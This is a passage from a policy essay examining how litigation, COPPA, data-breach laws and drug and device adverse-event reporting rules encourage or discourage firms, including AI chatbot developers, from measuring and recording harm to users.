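Attorneys general depend less on discovery than private plaintiffs do because they can ask for records before they sue. *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a coalition of them had already requested information from OpenAI on a wide range of topics. They can also argue that the company misled the public without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A study of how common a harm is among all users would therefore usually be more useful to a state than to one family, which needs to know what happened to its own child.

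### Does candor backfire?

In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue that AI companies that warn honestly about their products create evidence that harm was foreseeable. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," they write, and they expect companies' lawyers to push for less of it. They add that defense lawyers will probably reply that the companies warned often and took pains to protect users.

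The Raine case partly supports the argument. In August 2025, four months after Raine's death, OpenAI published safety results for its new model, GPT-5. The family's lawyers point out that GPT-4o, the model Raine used, had scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent it one message at a time, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. They also quote an OpenAI blog post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. American courts usually don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence, but this rule often doesn't cover later tests, and in California it doesn't apply to strict liability claims.

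But the family is also citing the lack of a test as evidence against OpenAI. They allege that the company evaluated GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages before release, though it had designed the model for long conversations. The value of a test in court depends heavily on what the company does after seeing the results. If OpenAI had tested long conversations earlier and fixed the problem, the results would have been good evidence of care. If it had seen a score of 73.5% and released the model anyway, the results would have hurt its defense more than having none.

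General warnings matter less than results like these. An executive who says AI could cause a catastrophe hasn't told anyone that a particular chatbot becomes less safe after a hundred messages. Such statements are also a weak defense, because a parent who reads them doesn't learn what to watch for.

Saying less about a known danger also carries a legal risk, because it could strengthen a claim like the states' main one, that OpenAI promised safety and failed to disclose known risks. A company that never measured the danger would have no findings to hide, but it would have trouble justifying a claim that its product was safe. VandeHei and Allen's prediction is therefore most plausible for a company that makes few promises about safety, but a company selling a chatbot to families would find it hard to avoid such promises.

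In its public answer to the states, OpenAI said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures may help OpenAI, but an average reveals little about the heaviest users. Raine's family alleges that he was spending 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT by March 2025, about 15 times as long. A company that can calculate the average can probably also count the teenagers who spend more than three hours a day, and a plaintiff's lawyer can ask whether it did.

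### What have developers changed?

The best-documented change in retention came from the court order in the New York Times case. OpenAI kept more conversations for about four months, then went back to its normal deletion schedule. It had offered zero retention to some business customers before the order, so the lawsuit doesn't explain why that option exists. In November 2025, while fighting the demand for 20 million conversations, OpenAI said it planned to let users encrypt their messages so that the company couldn't read them, and presented this as a privacy measure. Encryption would also leave OpenAI with less to hand over in discovery and make it harder to study how its chatbot affects people.

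Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, did the opposite in August 2025, when it extended how long it keeps conversations from 30 days to five years for consumers who let it train models on them. Future plaintiffs can therefore request far more records. Anthropic accepted that risk because the data help it improve its models and detect misuse. As noted earlier, a company will keep records despite the legal risk when they are valuable enough to the business.

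Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that several families had sued, stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations in November 2025. It has since settled with families. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes the wider wave of suits against chatbot makers. The ban reduces the number of children who can be hurt, which leaves the company with less harm to look for, but it must now estimate users' ages.

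Evidence from lawyers is much vaguer. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) advises chatbot companies to reassess their risks and says some have begun to change their policies to prepare for investigations. Its summary doesn't include the companies' names or whether they now record more or less.

Lawyers sometimes advise companies to run sensitive tests under a lawyer's direction, so that attorney-client privilege might cover the results. No AI developer appears to have announced doing this with its safety tests, but few companies would announce it. Outsiders might notice only that a developer had stopped publishing the results of a test.

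## What have privacy and data-breach laws done to what firms measure?

Long before the first chatbot statutes, American privacy law tied some of a company's duties to what it knew about its users. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires companies to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting, using or disclosing personal information from a child under 13. A service directed to children has these duties from the start, but a general-audience service, such as a search engine or most chatbots, has them only once it has actual knowledge that a user is under 13.

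The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main enforcer of COPPA, has long told general-audience services that they don't need to investigate their visitors' ages. Many of these services ban children under 13, ask new users for a date of birth and accept whatever they type. Yet nearly 40% of American children aged 8 to 12 use social media, according to a Surgeon General's advisory cited in the August 2026 judgment against Meta by the First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe.

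A company that studies its users more closely can end up worse off, because regulators can use its findings as evidence against it. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $275 million to settle the FTC's claim that it had violated COPPA through its video game Fortnite. The FTC cited Epic's own user surveys, messages to player support and the sale of Fortnite toys to argue that Epic knew many of its players were children. Another game company might reasonably conclude that it should stop surveying its players.

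Suppose a chatbot has two million American users and bans children under 13, but 60,000 of its users (3%) are younger. If the company identifies them, it has to get their parents' consent or delete their data. COPPA penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. If the deletion process misses 1% of the children, or 600, and each counts as a violation, the maximum fine is more than $30 million. If the company had never checked, it could have argued that it had no actual knowledge of any of the 60,000, though that argument would fail if a court found it willfully blind.

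### What the New Mexico court could not order

After the jury's $375 million verdict against Meta, the court held a second trial, without a jury, on what the company should do about the harm. New Mexico asked for strict age checks on Facebook and Instagram. The court agreed that the platforms could not be safe for adolescents unless Meta knew with substantial certainty who was over 13 and who was over 18. But the FTC's rule under COPPA defines "collection" to include asking a child for personal data and passively tracking a child online. The court held that COPPA therefore barred it from ordering Meta to do either, even to find out a user's age.

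The problem is worst around age 13. Meta can often estimate or verify the age of a user who is nearly 18 from her driver's license, passport or purchase history, but a 12-year-old usually has none of these.

The court also found that COPPA was hindering Meta's efforts to train a classifier to predict the ages of its youngest users, because the act restricts the data that would make the predictions more accurate. To tell a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old, a classifier needs examples of both, labeled with their real ages. But once Meta knows that a user is 12, it has to delete her data or get a parent's consent, so it loses many of the examples it most needs.

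Even without COPPA, the court might have ordered less than the state wanted. It had jurisdiction over only one social media company, Meta, and expected that a difficult sign-up process there would send teenagers to competitors. It could not order app stores or phone companies to share what they know about users' ages. It also rejected some of the state's ideas as unworkable, including having children appear before a judge to establish their age.

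The court instead adopted a set of measures that Meta had proposed, calling them "far from ideal or sufficient". Many of them rely on information Meta already has:

- Meta must check profiles, posts and comments in New Mexico for signs that users have admitted to a different age.
- When it removes an account because the user is under 13, it must look for other young children among that user's friends.
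- It must try to build a model within two years that predicts whether a user is under 13, using its best efforts "in light of COPPA limitations".
- It must ask users it believes are under 13 for proof of age, and mark their accounts for deletion if they don't provide it within 30 days.

The last measure is hard to reconcile with the court's view that it couldn't order Meta to ask children for personal data. The court doesn't explain the difference, though Meta's own offer to do this may have mattered.

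Meta has to report on its progress twice a year for five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond. The order could therefore make Meta measure more than COPPA alone would, although perhaps not soon.

### The FTC's promise not to sue

The FTC had tried to remove this obstacle six months earlier. On February 25, 2026, its two commissioners voted to issue the FTC's *COPPA* enforcement policy statement. In it they promised not to sue general-audience services for collecting personal information without parental consent, as long as the services did so to determine a user's age. The promise also covers services that are directed partly to children but don't target them as their main audience. A company has to meet six conditions:

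- It uses the information only to determine age.
- It deletes the information promptly afterward.
- It shares the information only with outside firms that it has reasonable grounds to trust, and gets their assurances in writing.
- It explains the practice clearly to parents and children in its privacy policy.
- It keeps the information reasonably secure.
- It takes reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be accurate.

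It must also comply with COPPA in every other respect. Keller and Heckman's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting Age-Verification Technology* (2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, calling for such an exception in the COPPA Rule itself in January 2025, when the FTC finished revising the rule without one. The revised rule may even have made some age checks riskier. EMARKETER's *As COPPA tightens children's data rules, marketers turn to context* (2026) reports that from April 22, 2026, the definition of personal information includes biometrics, which could affect companies that estimate age by scanning a face.

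The New Mexico court did not think the FTC's promise was enough. The statement creates no legal rights, and the FTC can still bring a case or change its policy. The COPPA Rule is also unchanged, so a judge who ordered Meta to collect children's data would be relying on one agency's decision not to enforce it. The FTC has said it intends to review the rule. An amendment that allowed age checks would address the court's objection far better than the statement.

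Companies also face a risk from state attorneys general, who can enforce COPPA and aren't bound by the FTC's promise, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026). The promise also doesn't cover the use of children's data to train age-estimation models, the problem the New Mexico court identified in Meta's case. Nor does it give new protection to a company that wants to keep the results of a check so that it can recognize a banned child who returns, such as an 11-year-old who fails the check and tries again the next day with an older sibling's face.

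Most importantly, the promise covers only the age check, not the company's duties after it. The FTC explains in a footnote that if a service's age check identifies a user as 11, the service has actual knowledge that she is a child. White's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* quotes Laura Riposo VanDruff, a former FTC official now in private practice, as saying that this "puts companies in a bind". The FTC wants companies to check ages, but a company that does so increases its legal exposure if the rest of its COPPA program is weak. VanDruff adds that knowing a user is a minor may also trigger duties under state laws, such as stricter default settings and risk assessments.

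### Less data or less knowledge?

Privacy law is supposed to make companies collect less data. If a chatbot company decides not to scan users' faces because it doesn't want to store pictures of children, COPPA has worked as Congress intended. The company knows less about its users, but hackers can't steal pictures of children that it never took.

Suppose a second company already stores every conversation, including many in which users mention their fifth-grade teachers. It could run a classifier over the text to find likely 10-year-olds, but its lawyers advise against this because the company would then have actual knowledge that these users are children. The children's conversations stay on its servers, and the company may keep using them to improve its model. Not running the classifier shields the company from COPPA's duties but gives the children no more privacy.

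Both companies can truthfully say that they do not check ages and are respecting COPPA. To tell them apart, a regulator could ask what each one stores about users it suspects are children. A company worried about privacy should be willing to delete the fifth-graders' conversations, or at least stop training on them, while one that only wants to avoid knowing that users are children will prefer to keep the conversations without looking at them.

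A company can also have both motives, and their effects can't always be separated. Even the first company will have trouble measuring harm to children, because it doesn't know which users are children. It could estimate how many of its users talk about self-harm in a week, but not how many of them are 12. If a chatbot is fairly safe for adults but seriously harms younger users, an average across all ages may hide that harm.

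A law can avoid some of this by imposing duties that don't depend on what a firm knows. California's SB 1119 requires an operator that doesn't check ages to treat every user as a child, so the operator can't escape its duties by refusing to collect age data. Adults then get a more restricted chatbot, and the operator may lose some of them as customers. The operator still won't be able to tell how its product affects 12-year-olds in particular.

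Researchers could get some of that information without identifying anyone. For example, a company could pay an outside group to survey parents who agree to take part and to report only the totals. The company might then learn that about 4% of its users are probably under 13, but not which ones. A lawyer might still worry about the total, given how the FTC used Epic's surveys.

### Does a duty to report breaches discourage detection?

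Data-breach laws could similarly discourage companies from looking for breaches. They generally require a company to notify the people affected, a regulator or both after it discovers unauthorized access to personal data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, a company normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator once it becomes aware of a breach. A company that never detects a breach doesn't have to send notices that might drive away customers or lead to lawsuits.

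Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, model a duty to report breaches to a regulator. A firm invests in security but may still suffer a breach. If it detects the breach, it decides whether to report it. Reporting has a disclosure cost, such as paperwork and damage to the firm's reputation. If the firm doesn't report and an auditor finds the breach, the firm pays both the disclosure cost and a sanction.

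Let q be the disclosure cost, S the sanction and a the chance of an audit. A firm that has detected a breach pays q if it reports and a × (q + S) on average if it conceals. It will therefore report if

a ≥ q / (q + S).

With a disclosure cost of $200,000 and a sanction of $1 million, the chance of an audit has to be at least one in six. If the disclosure cost and the sanction are equal, it has to be one in two. Laube and Böhme point out that Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees, so at that rate regulators there would need around 40,000 audits each period. They could audit less if they raised the sanction.

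The model can't show directly whether the duty to report discourages detection, because Laube and Böhme hold the firm's ability to detect breaches fixed, at 80% in their illustrations. But the same costs can be used to compare a breach that an honest firm detects with one it misses. The table leaves out the direct damage from the breach.

| Chance of an audit | Honest firm detects and reports | Honest firm never notices |
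|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| 25% | $200,000 | $300,000 |

If the chance of an audit is 10%, the honest firm saves $80,000 by missing the breach, but at 25% it pays an extra $100,000. It breaks even at a one-in-six chance, the same threshold as for reporting. A dishonest firm has less reason to avoid detecting breaches, because when audits are rare it can find and fix the breach without reporting it.

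At a 25% chance of an audit, detecting breaches saves a firm money only because the auditor can't tell ignorance from concealment, so a firm that missed its breach owes the full sanction. Laube and Böhme regard this as a drawback because it penalizes honest mistakes. But exempting firms that missed their breaches would remove the incentive to look. Those firms would pay only the disclosure cost, and only if audited, for an average of $50,000, compared with $200,000 for a firm that detected and reported its breach.

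These figures also leave out the main reason companies look for intruders, which is to stop them. If early detection prevents $500,000 of damage, the honest firm should look for intruders whichever audit rate applies. This incentive is weaker for chatbot developers, because an intruder often hurts the company along with its customers, while a user's worsening depression may cost the developer nothing.

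A second model, in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), has firms divide their spending between detecting breaches and preventing them. In the model, firms with a duty to share information spent too much on detection and too little on prevention, although some enforcement practices could shift their priorities toward prevention. So a duty to report can make a firm look for breaches more rather than less if the regulator is likely to discover what the firm missed.

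No published study appears to have measured whether notification laws changed how often real companies detect breaches. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) describes the closest work, by the economist Raviv Murciano-Goroff. He reconstructed when about 214,000 companies updated their web server software in the years before and after California passed its notification law. Updates help prevent breaches, but they are weak evidence of whether a company would notice one.

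The number of breaches that companies report doesn't settle the question either, because it can rise when hackers attack more often, when companies detect more breaches, or when they become more willing to report them. Detection does seem to have become faster. In cases investigated by Mandiant, a security company, the median time before someone noticed an intruder fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 days in 2023. But part of that fall comes from ransomware, whose operators announce themselves to demand payment, so it can't be credited to notification laws.

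### Investigations that nobody writes down

The evidence is better on what companies record after they find a breach. Lawyers now direct many of these investigations, partly to bring the findings under attorney-client privilege. CrowdStrike, a security firm, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked him for a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to list "all the screw ups".

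Several lawyers said they had changed their practice after a 2020 ruling against Capital One, a bank that had lost the data of about 100 million people. A federal court ordered the bank to give plaintiffs the report that investigators had written for its lawyers. One lawyer told interviewers that about 75% of his cases had produced written reports before the ruling and more than 75% now produced none. This is unusually direct evidence that a change in discovery law affected what companies write down, although it relies on people's memories, not a count of reports.

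Lawyers also changed the reports that investigators did write. Some banned adjectives and adverbs. A former investigator remembered spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a server was vulnerable. Several lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations, because if an investigator recommends nine improvements and the client makes only three, a plaintiff can cite the other six against the client after the next breach.

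The lawyers were least likely to want a report when the company's security had been very poor or when they expected a lawsuit. One said he would commission a full report if nobody's personal information had been stolen, because then nobody outside the company would see the report. Companies may therefore record the fewest lessons from the breaches that hurt the most people. Schwarcz and colleagues found that investigators worried about this. Without a report, a company may struggle to reconstruct what happened a year later or to judge whether its repairs worked.

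The researchers acknowledge that their interviews can't show how common a practice is across companies. Their sample included no in-house lawyers and leaned toward lawyers who handle breaches for insurers' clients, a group especially likely to avoid reports. They also considered whether the emphasis on secrecy exists because it helps outside lawyers keep control of profitable work.

These companies still investigated, and generally had to, because they couldn't remove an intruder without finding out how he got in. Fear of lawsuits changed what they wrote down much more than how they investigated. An AI developer looking into a user's death could also limit the written record by having engineers brief its lawyers in person. But it is under less pressure to investigate, because its chatbot will keep running even if nobody finds out what went wrong.

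Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping breach investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence. A company could then write down frank recommendations without having to give them to plaintiffs, but it couldn't keep the facts of the breach secret. Insurers could also insist on a written record, because clients want their claims paid. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers of AI agents encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling a major claim. In the interviews, however, lawyers often refused to share written findings with insurers for fear of waiving privilege.

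### When the missing log is the violation

Regulators can sometimes get companies to keep records anyway. One lawyer in the study said that HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records, and the GDPR often require clients to document what they found. His firm writes a separate report for that purpose, which may be less candid than the privileged one it keeps to itself.

HIPAA also makes ignorance a poor defense. Its fines increase with the organization's level of fault. The table shows the amounts before inflation adjustments.

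| Level of fault | Fine per violation |
|---|---|
| Didn't know, and wouldn't have known with reasonable diligence | $100–$50,000 |
| Knew or should have known, but without willful neglect | $1,000–$50,000 |
| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $10,000–$50,000 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | At least $50,000 |

Under HIPAA, a hospital that didn't know about a violation qualifies for the lowest level of fines only if reasonable diligence wouldn't have revealed it. A hospital can avoid a fine altogether if it corrects the violation within 30 days and wasn't guilty of willful neglect. The 30 days, like the deadline for notifying patients of a breach, start when the hospital knew or should have known, so it can't delay them by not looking. COPPA's actual-knowledge test gives general-audience services no comparable reason to find out whether their users are children.

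Hospitals must also log activity in systems that contain electronic patient records, and review the logs regularly. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, which runs hospitals in Florida, paid $5.5 million to settle a HIPAA case. Someone had used a former employee's login every day for a year to open patients' records, affecting 80,000 people. Federal regulators noted that Memorial's own risk analyses had identified the problem several times. Those analyses counted against Memorial, as critics of liability would predict, but regulators also faulted it for not reviewing its logs.

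Regulators have taken a similar view outside medicine. In 2025 the FTC accused GoDaddy, a large web hosting company, of failing to log and monitor security events adequately, and required it to set up a security program. Britain's privacy regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million in 2020, partly for poor monitoring, after hackers went unnoticed for four years in the systems of a hotel group Marriott had bought. In the earlier model, such cases raise the chance that a company has to pay even if it never looked for problems.

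Most consumer chatbots fall outside HIPAA, which mainly covers health care providers, insurers and the firms that handle records for them. HIPAA's logging rule also covers only part of what a developer would need to measure. An audit log can show that someone opened 80,000 patients' records, but HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to find out how many of those patients later had their identities stolen.

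## What have drug and device makers done under duties to report harm?

Drug companies must follow up when their product may have hurt someone, a duty HIPAA doesn't impose on hospitals. Regulators require this monitoring of approved medicines, called pharmacovigilance, because the trials before approval are too small to reveal rare side effects. If a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 patients, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including any case. Among a million patients, there would be about 100 cases.

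### What a company has to report

eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a drug company to report any event that is both serious and unexpected to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices in the United States. The company has 15 calendar days from when it first receives the information. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it. If a patient or doctor tells the company about such an event, the company has to report it even if it doubts that the drug was the cause.

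A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event. The report doesn't have to name the patient. The FDA's draft guidance *Postmarketing Safety Reporting for Human Drugs and Biological Products Including Vaccines* (2001) explains that "some patients got anaphylaxis" is too vague, while "an elderly woman had anaphylaxis" is enough. If any of the four elements is missing, the company has to look for it, so it can't avoid a report by asking no questions. The FDA wanted a nurse or other health professional to call the person who reported the event, and the company to keep a record of failed attempts.

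Some parts of the rule make it less risky to know about harm. A report doesn't count as an admission that the drug caused the injury. A company must file a 15-day report on an event in its own post-approval study only if it concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused the event, so a study of elderly patients doesn't produce a report for every death. Lawyers can still use the reports a company received. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court let investors sue the maker of a cold remedy for not telling them about reports that users had lost their sense of smell.

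Ignoring reports is risky too. A drug company must keep records for ten years of every adverse event it knows about. If it fails to keep these records or make required reports, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval, which ends its sales. A chatbot developer that deletes conversations after 30 days faces no comparable threat.

But these duties apply to information that a company has "obtained or otherwise received". They don't clearly require a company to look for patients who have never contacted it.

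### Which websites a company has to check

Regulators have recently settled much of this for online sources. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) and the FDA's *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026), which became final in March, are the European and American versions of an international standard. In the European Union, companies had until September 18, 2026 to adapt, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026). The table lists the main expectations, which local rules can change.

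| Where the harm appears | Should the company look? | When the reporting clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Its own website, app or social media page | Yes, regularly | When a post contains the four elements |
| Someone else's site, during a planned search | It doesn't have to search, but must deal with what it finds | When a reviewer finds an event with the four elements |
| Someone else's site, seen by chance | It doesn't have to search, but must review what an employee saw | When the company has the four elements |
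| Existing medical or insurance records, in a study | Only if it chooses to do the study | Individual reports usually not needed |

A company gains nothing by leaving comments on its own pages unread, because the reporting deadline runs anyway. A daily fine that starts with the violation works the same way. On other people's sites, a company that never looks has nothing to report. If it does look, it must record the purpose, sources and method of its search, then process each adverse event it comes across. In comments published by the European Medicines Agency, one respondent called follow-up on such sites "not realistic/feasible".

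The exemption for existing records is more encouraging. A company can search a million insurance claims for heart attacks without reporting each one it finds, although it still has to tell regulators about important findings. An AI law could treat prevalence estimates the same way, so that a developer that sampled 10,000 conversations would have to report one result to the regulator instead of each harmful conversation.

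### When Facebook opened its comments

Until August 2011, Facebook let drug companies turn off public comments on their pages. Many did, partly because they weren't sure whether the FDA would make them report side effects that visitors mentioned, according to Dolan's *Drugmakers must allow visitor comments on Facebook pages* (2011). From August 15, Facebook allowed this only on pages for individual prescription drugs, so companies had to decide whether to keep a channel through which patients could tell them about side effects.

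Several companies closed Facebook pages instead of opening them to comments. AstraZeneca shut "Take on Depression", which had about 1,100 followers. Johnson & Johnson shut four pages about attention deficit disorder, arthritis and psoriasis with more than 40,000 followers in total, according to a Washington Post article that Duck reprints in *Pharma Companies Closing Down Facebook Sites*. Both companies sold drugs for the conditions their pages covered. Psychiatric News' *Drug Firms Unhappy With Facebook Rule Change* (2011) noted that a company might have to report a side effect it learned of from a post.

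The companies also worried that a visitor might recommend a drug for an unapproved use, and the FDA hadn't explained whether the company would then be responsible, according to WBAA's *Why drug companies are shy about sharing*. But Johnson & Johnson kept most of its more than 60 pages, which already allowed comments. Boehringer Ingelheim, a German drugmaker, kept all of its pages active and said it reported any comments that met the criteria. Within days, some companies told The Washington Post that they had seen no troublesome comments (*More drug companies close Facebook pages as walls open*, 2011). The Tan Sheet, a trade newsletter, later suggested in *Firms Navigate Social Media Safely Following Loss Of Facebook Protection* that several companies may have closed their pages too early.

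Few comments would have met the criteria as first posted. In 2008 Nielsen, a market research company, examined 500 health-related messages posted online. Only one contained all four elements, but 56 contained enough identifying information for a company to ask for the rest. At that rate, a company whose page received 1,000 similar messages a month could expect about two complete reports and more than 100 people to contact. In a later study of Twitter, Clark Freifeld and colleagues examined some 60,000 posts and found that about 4,400, or roughly 7%, resembled side-effect reports, though many of these would also have lacked an element.

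The closures are fairly good evidence that some companies will give up a source of information when knowing more creates work and legal risk. The years of blocked comments are probably better evidence, because Facebook let companies choose whether to allow comments and many chose not to. The loss to drug safety may have been small, since patients could still call the company, tell a doctor or post somewhere else. The current guideline wouldn't have prevented that loss, because it requires companies to screen any pages they run but doesn't require them to run pages.

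### Late reports

*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) found that companies missed the 15-day deadline for 160,383, or 9.94%, of more than 1.6 million reports that the FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014. About a quarter of the late reports involved a death, and reports of deaths were more likely to be late than others. The researchers thought companies might be spending extra time verifying deaths, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA by 15-day* (2015), but the rule doesn't allow extra time for that.

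Medical device makers normally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions. (In Europe they have ten days for a death, as *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* explains.) Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared the date on which each company said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. Their 4.4 million reports, from September 2019 to December 2022, divide as follows:

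- 71% arrived within 30 days.
- 4.5% arrived between 31 and 180 days.
- 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days.
- 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts more than 1.2 million reports as late, but that figure includes the 685,000 with unusable dates. About 600,000 were demonstrably late. In contrast to the drug study, deaths were reported late less often than malfunctions, in about 7% of all death reports and 14% of all malfunction reports.

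Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late device reports, and 13 devices accounted for more than half, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). Because a few companies' procedures explain much of the total, the figures are weak evidence that device makers in general delay reporting.

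Both studies measure delays in reporting events that companies already knew about. Everhart and colleagues could not determine whether companies had knowingly withheld reports or were still checking them. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025) discusses both possibilities. Some delays are hard to explain by checking. An investigation by two news organizations, described in MedTech Dive, found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports before it told the FDA about crumbling foam in its breathing machines. Philips has said it evaluated the complaints case by case.

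Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps, says its late reports came instead from a review of two million old service records after an inspection. If the company had never opened those records, the study would have counted fewer late reports. A fine for every late report could therefore discourage other companies from searching their old records, unless inspectors were likely to search them first.

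Companies have faced little threat of fines so far. Rita Redberg, then editor of the journal that published the drug study, wrote that no company had faced discipline for missing the deadline, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. Everhart and colleagues think weak enforcement may have led companies to expect regulators to tolerate late reports, and they recommend warning letters and follow-up. Most reports still arrived on time, which suggests that routine procedures can produce a lot of reporting without large penalties. Neither study could include events that companies never reported.

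### Roche's unexamined reports

A company can also hold reports of harm that nobody has checked. During a routine British inspection in 2012, the Swiss drugmaker Roche identified about 80,000 reports from a program that helped American patients with insurance and deliveries. The reports included 15,161 deaths. According to the European Medicines Agency, nobody had evaluated the reports to decide whether they should be sent to European regulators.

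The number of deaths makes the failure sound worse than it was, because the program recorded every death, whatever the cause. It did so to manage insurance payments and shipments, and many of the patients were seriously ill. Roche said that the failure "was not intentional" and that the program had never sent the reports to the company's safety database (Medical Xpress, 2012). European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine* reports that another 1.2 million records from the program came to light later. The agency reviewed the additional data and found no important new safety concerns, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Infringement procedure against Roche*.

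The people who collected Roche's data were arranging payments and deliveries, and no one had connected their work to drug safety. Nothing in the published account suggests that Roche avoided the data for fear of what it contained. A chatbot company could miss reports of harm in a similar way if its billing staff hear from parents canceling a dead child's subscription.

In the first case under the EU's Penalties Regulation, Roche faced a possible fine of up to 5% of its EU turnover, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017). The European Commission closed the case in December 2017 without fining it. The Commission cited Roche's remedial work as one reason, according to the European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*. That outcome makes it safer to cooperate after an inspection but gives other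 companies little reason to search their own programs before inspectors arrive. The five-year investigation and the cost of reviewing the records may have given them a stronger reason.

Under the current guideline, companies should review everything they receive through patient support programs. But a program that only delivers a drug or hands out coupons doesn't count as one, as long as the company doesn't ask patients for medical information about their use of the drug. A company that adds a question about how patients are feeling takes on a duty to review the answers, so some companies may prefer not to ask.

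### Vioxx and the trial that Merck did not run

Even prompt reporting can fail to reveal that a drug makes a common illness more common. A doctor who sees an unusual case of liver failure may suspect a new drug, but a heart attack in a 65-year-old with arthritis seems unremarkable. The American company Merck began selling Vioxx to arthritis patients in 1999 as a painkiller gentler on the stomach.

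Merck ran a trial of about 8,000 patients to measure stomach problems. Twenty of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, against 4 of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck's scientists argued in 2000 that naproxen had protected the heart. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether naproxen had protected the heart.

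In May 2000, Merck executives considered and rejected a trial to measure Vioxx's risk to the heart, The New York Times reported in 2004. Scientists doubted that the trial was practical because it might have needed 50,000 patients. But a slide for the meeting also listed the lack of a "compelling marketing need" and the unfavorable message the trial would send. By 2003, Vioxx was bringing in about $2.5 billion a year.

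The answer came from another trial, which tested whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, within about a week of learning this. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle the resulting lawsuits, without admitting fault.

Merck maintained that it had acted responsibly. It had given the results of the naproxen trial to the FDA and published them, its earlier placebo-controlled studies had shown no clear danger, and it was collecting data on heart problems in other long trials. A review that Merck's board commissioned from a former federal judge concluded in 2006 that the company's executives had acted in good faith. Independent monitors were watching the polyp trial for exactly this kind of harm, which is strong evidence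 that Merck hadn't stopped looking altogether. Still, a company that wanted an answer as soon as possible would probably have started a dedicated trial in 2000. The settlement equaled about two years of Vioxx sales, so selling the drug through four years of uncertainty may still have been profitable.

### Evidence the manufacturer does not control

Patients and doctors can report side effects directly to the FDA, which gives a company a reason to report the same events, since the agency may already know about them. This check is weak for devices, where manufacturers supply more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's database (Schneider 2025, *Study*). *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered harm connected with a device, but only 17% had ever reported any.

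Inspections do more to expose what a company has failed to read, as Roche's case shows. European regulators updated their inspection guidance in 2026. It covers a company's contractors even if their contracts don't mention inspections, according to RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Regulators can also order companies to run studies they would rather avoid. Three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA power to require trials of drugs already on the market when other evidence can't answer a serious safety question. A company that refuses can face a fine of $250,000 for a violation, and the fine can double every 30 days, up to a cap, if the violation continues after a notice.

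Outside databases depend least on the manufacturer. Before Merck withdrew Vioxx, David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues studied the records of about 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider. They found more serious heart disease among patients taking high doses of Vioxx than among similar patients on a rival drug. Merck could not prevent a study like this or delete the prescription records it used. The 2007 law also led to Sentinel, a network that lets the FDA query insurers' and hospitals' records about millions of patients.

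### What AI lacks

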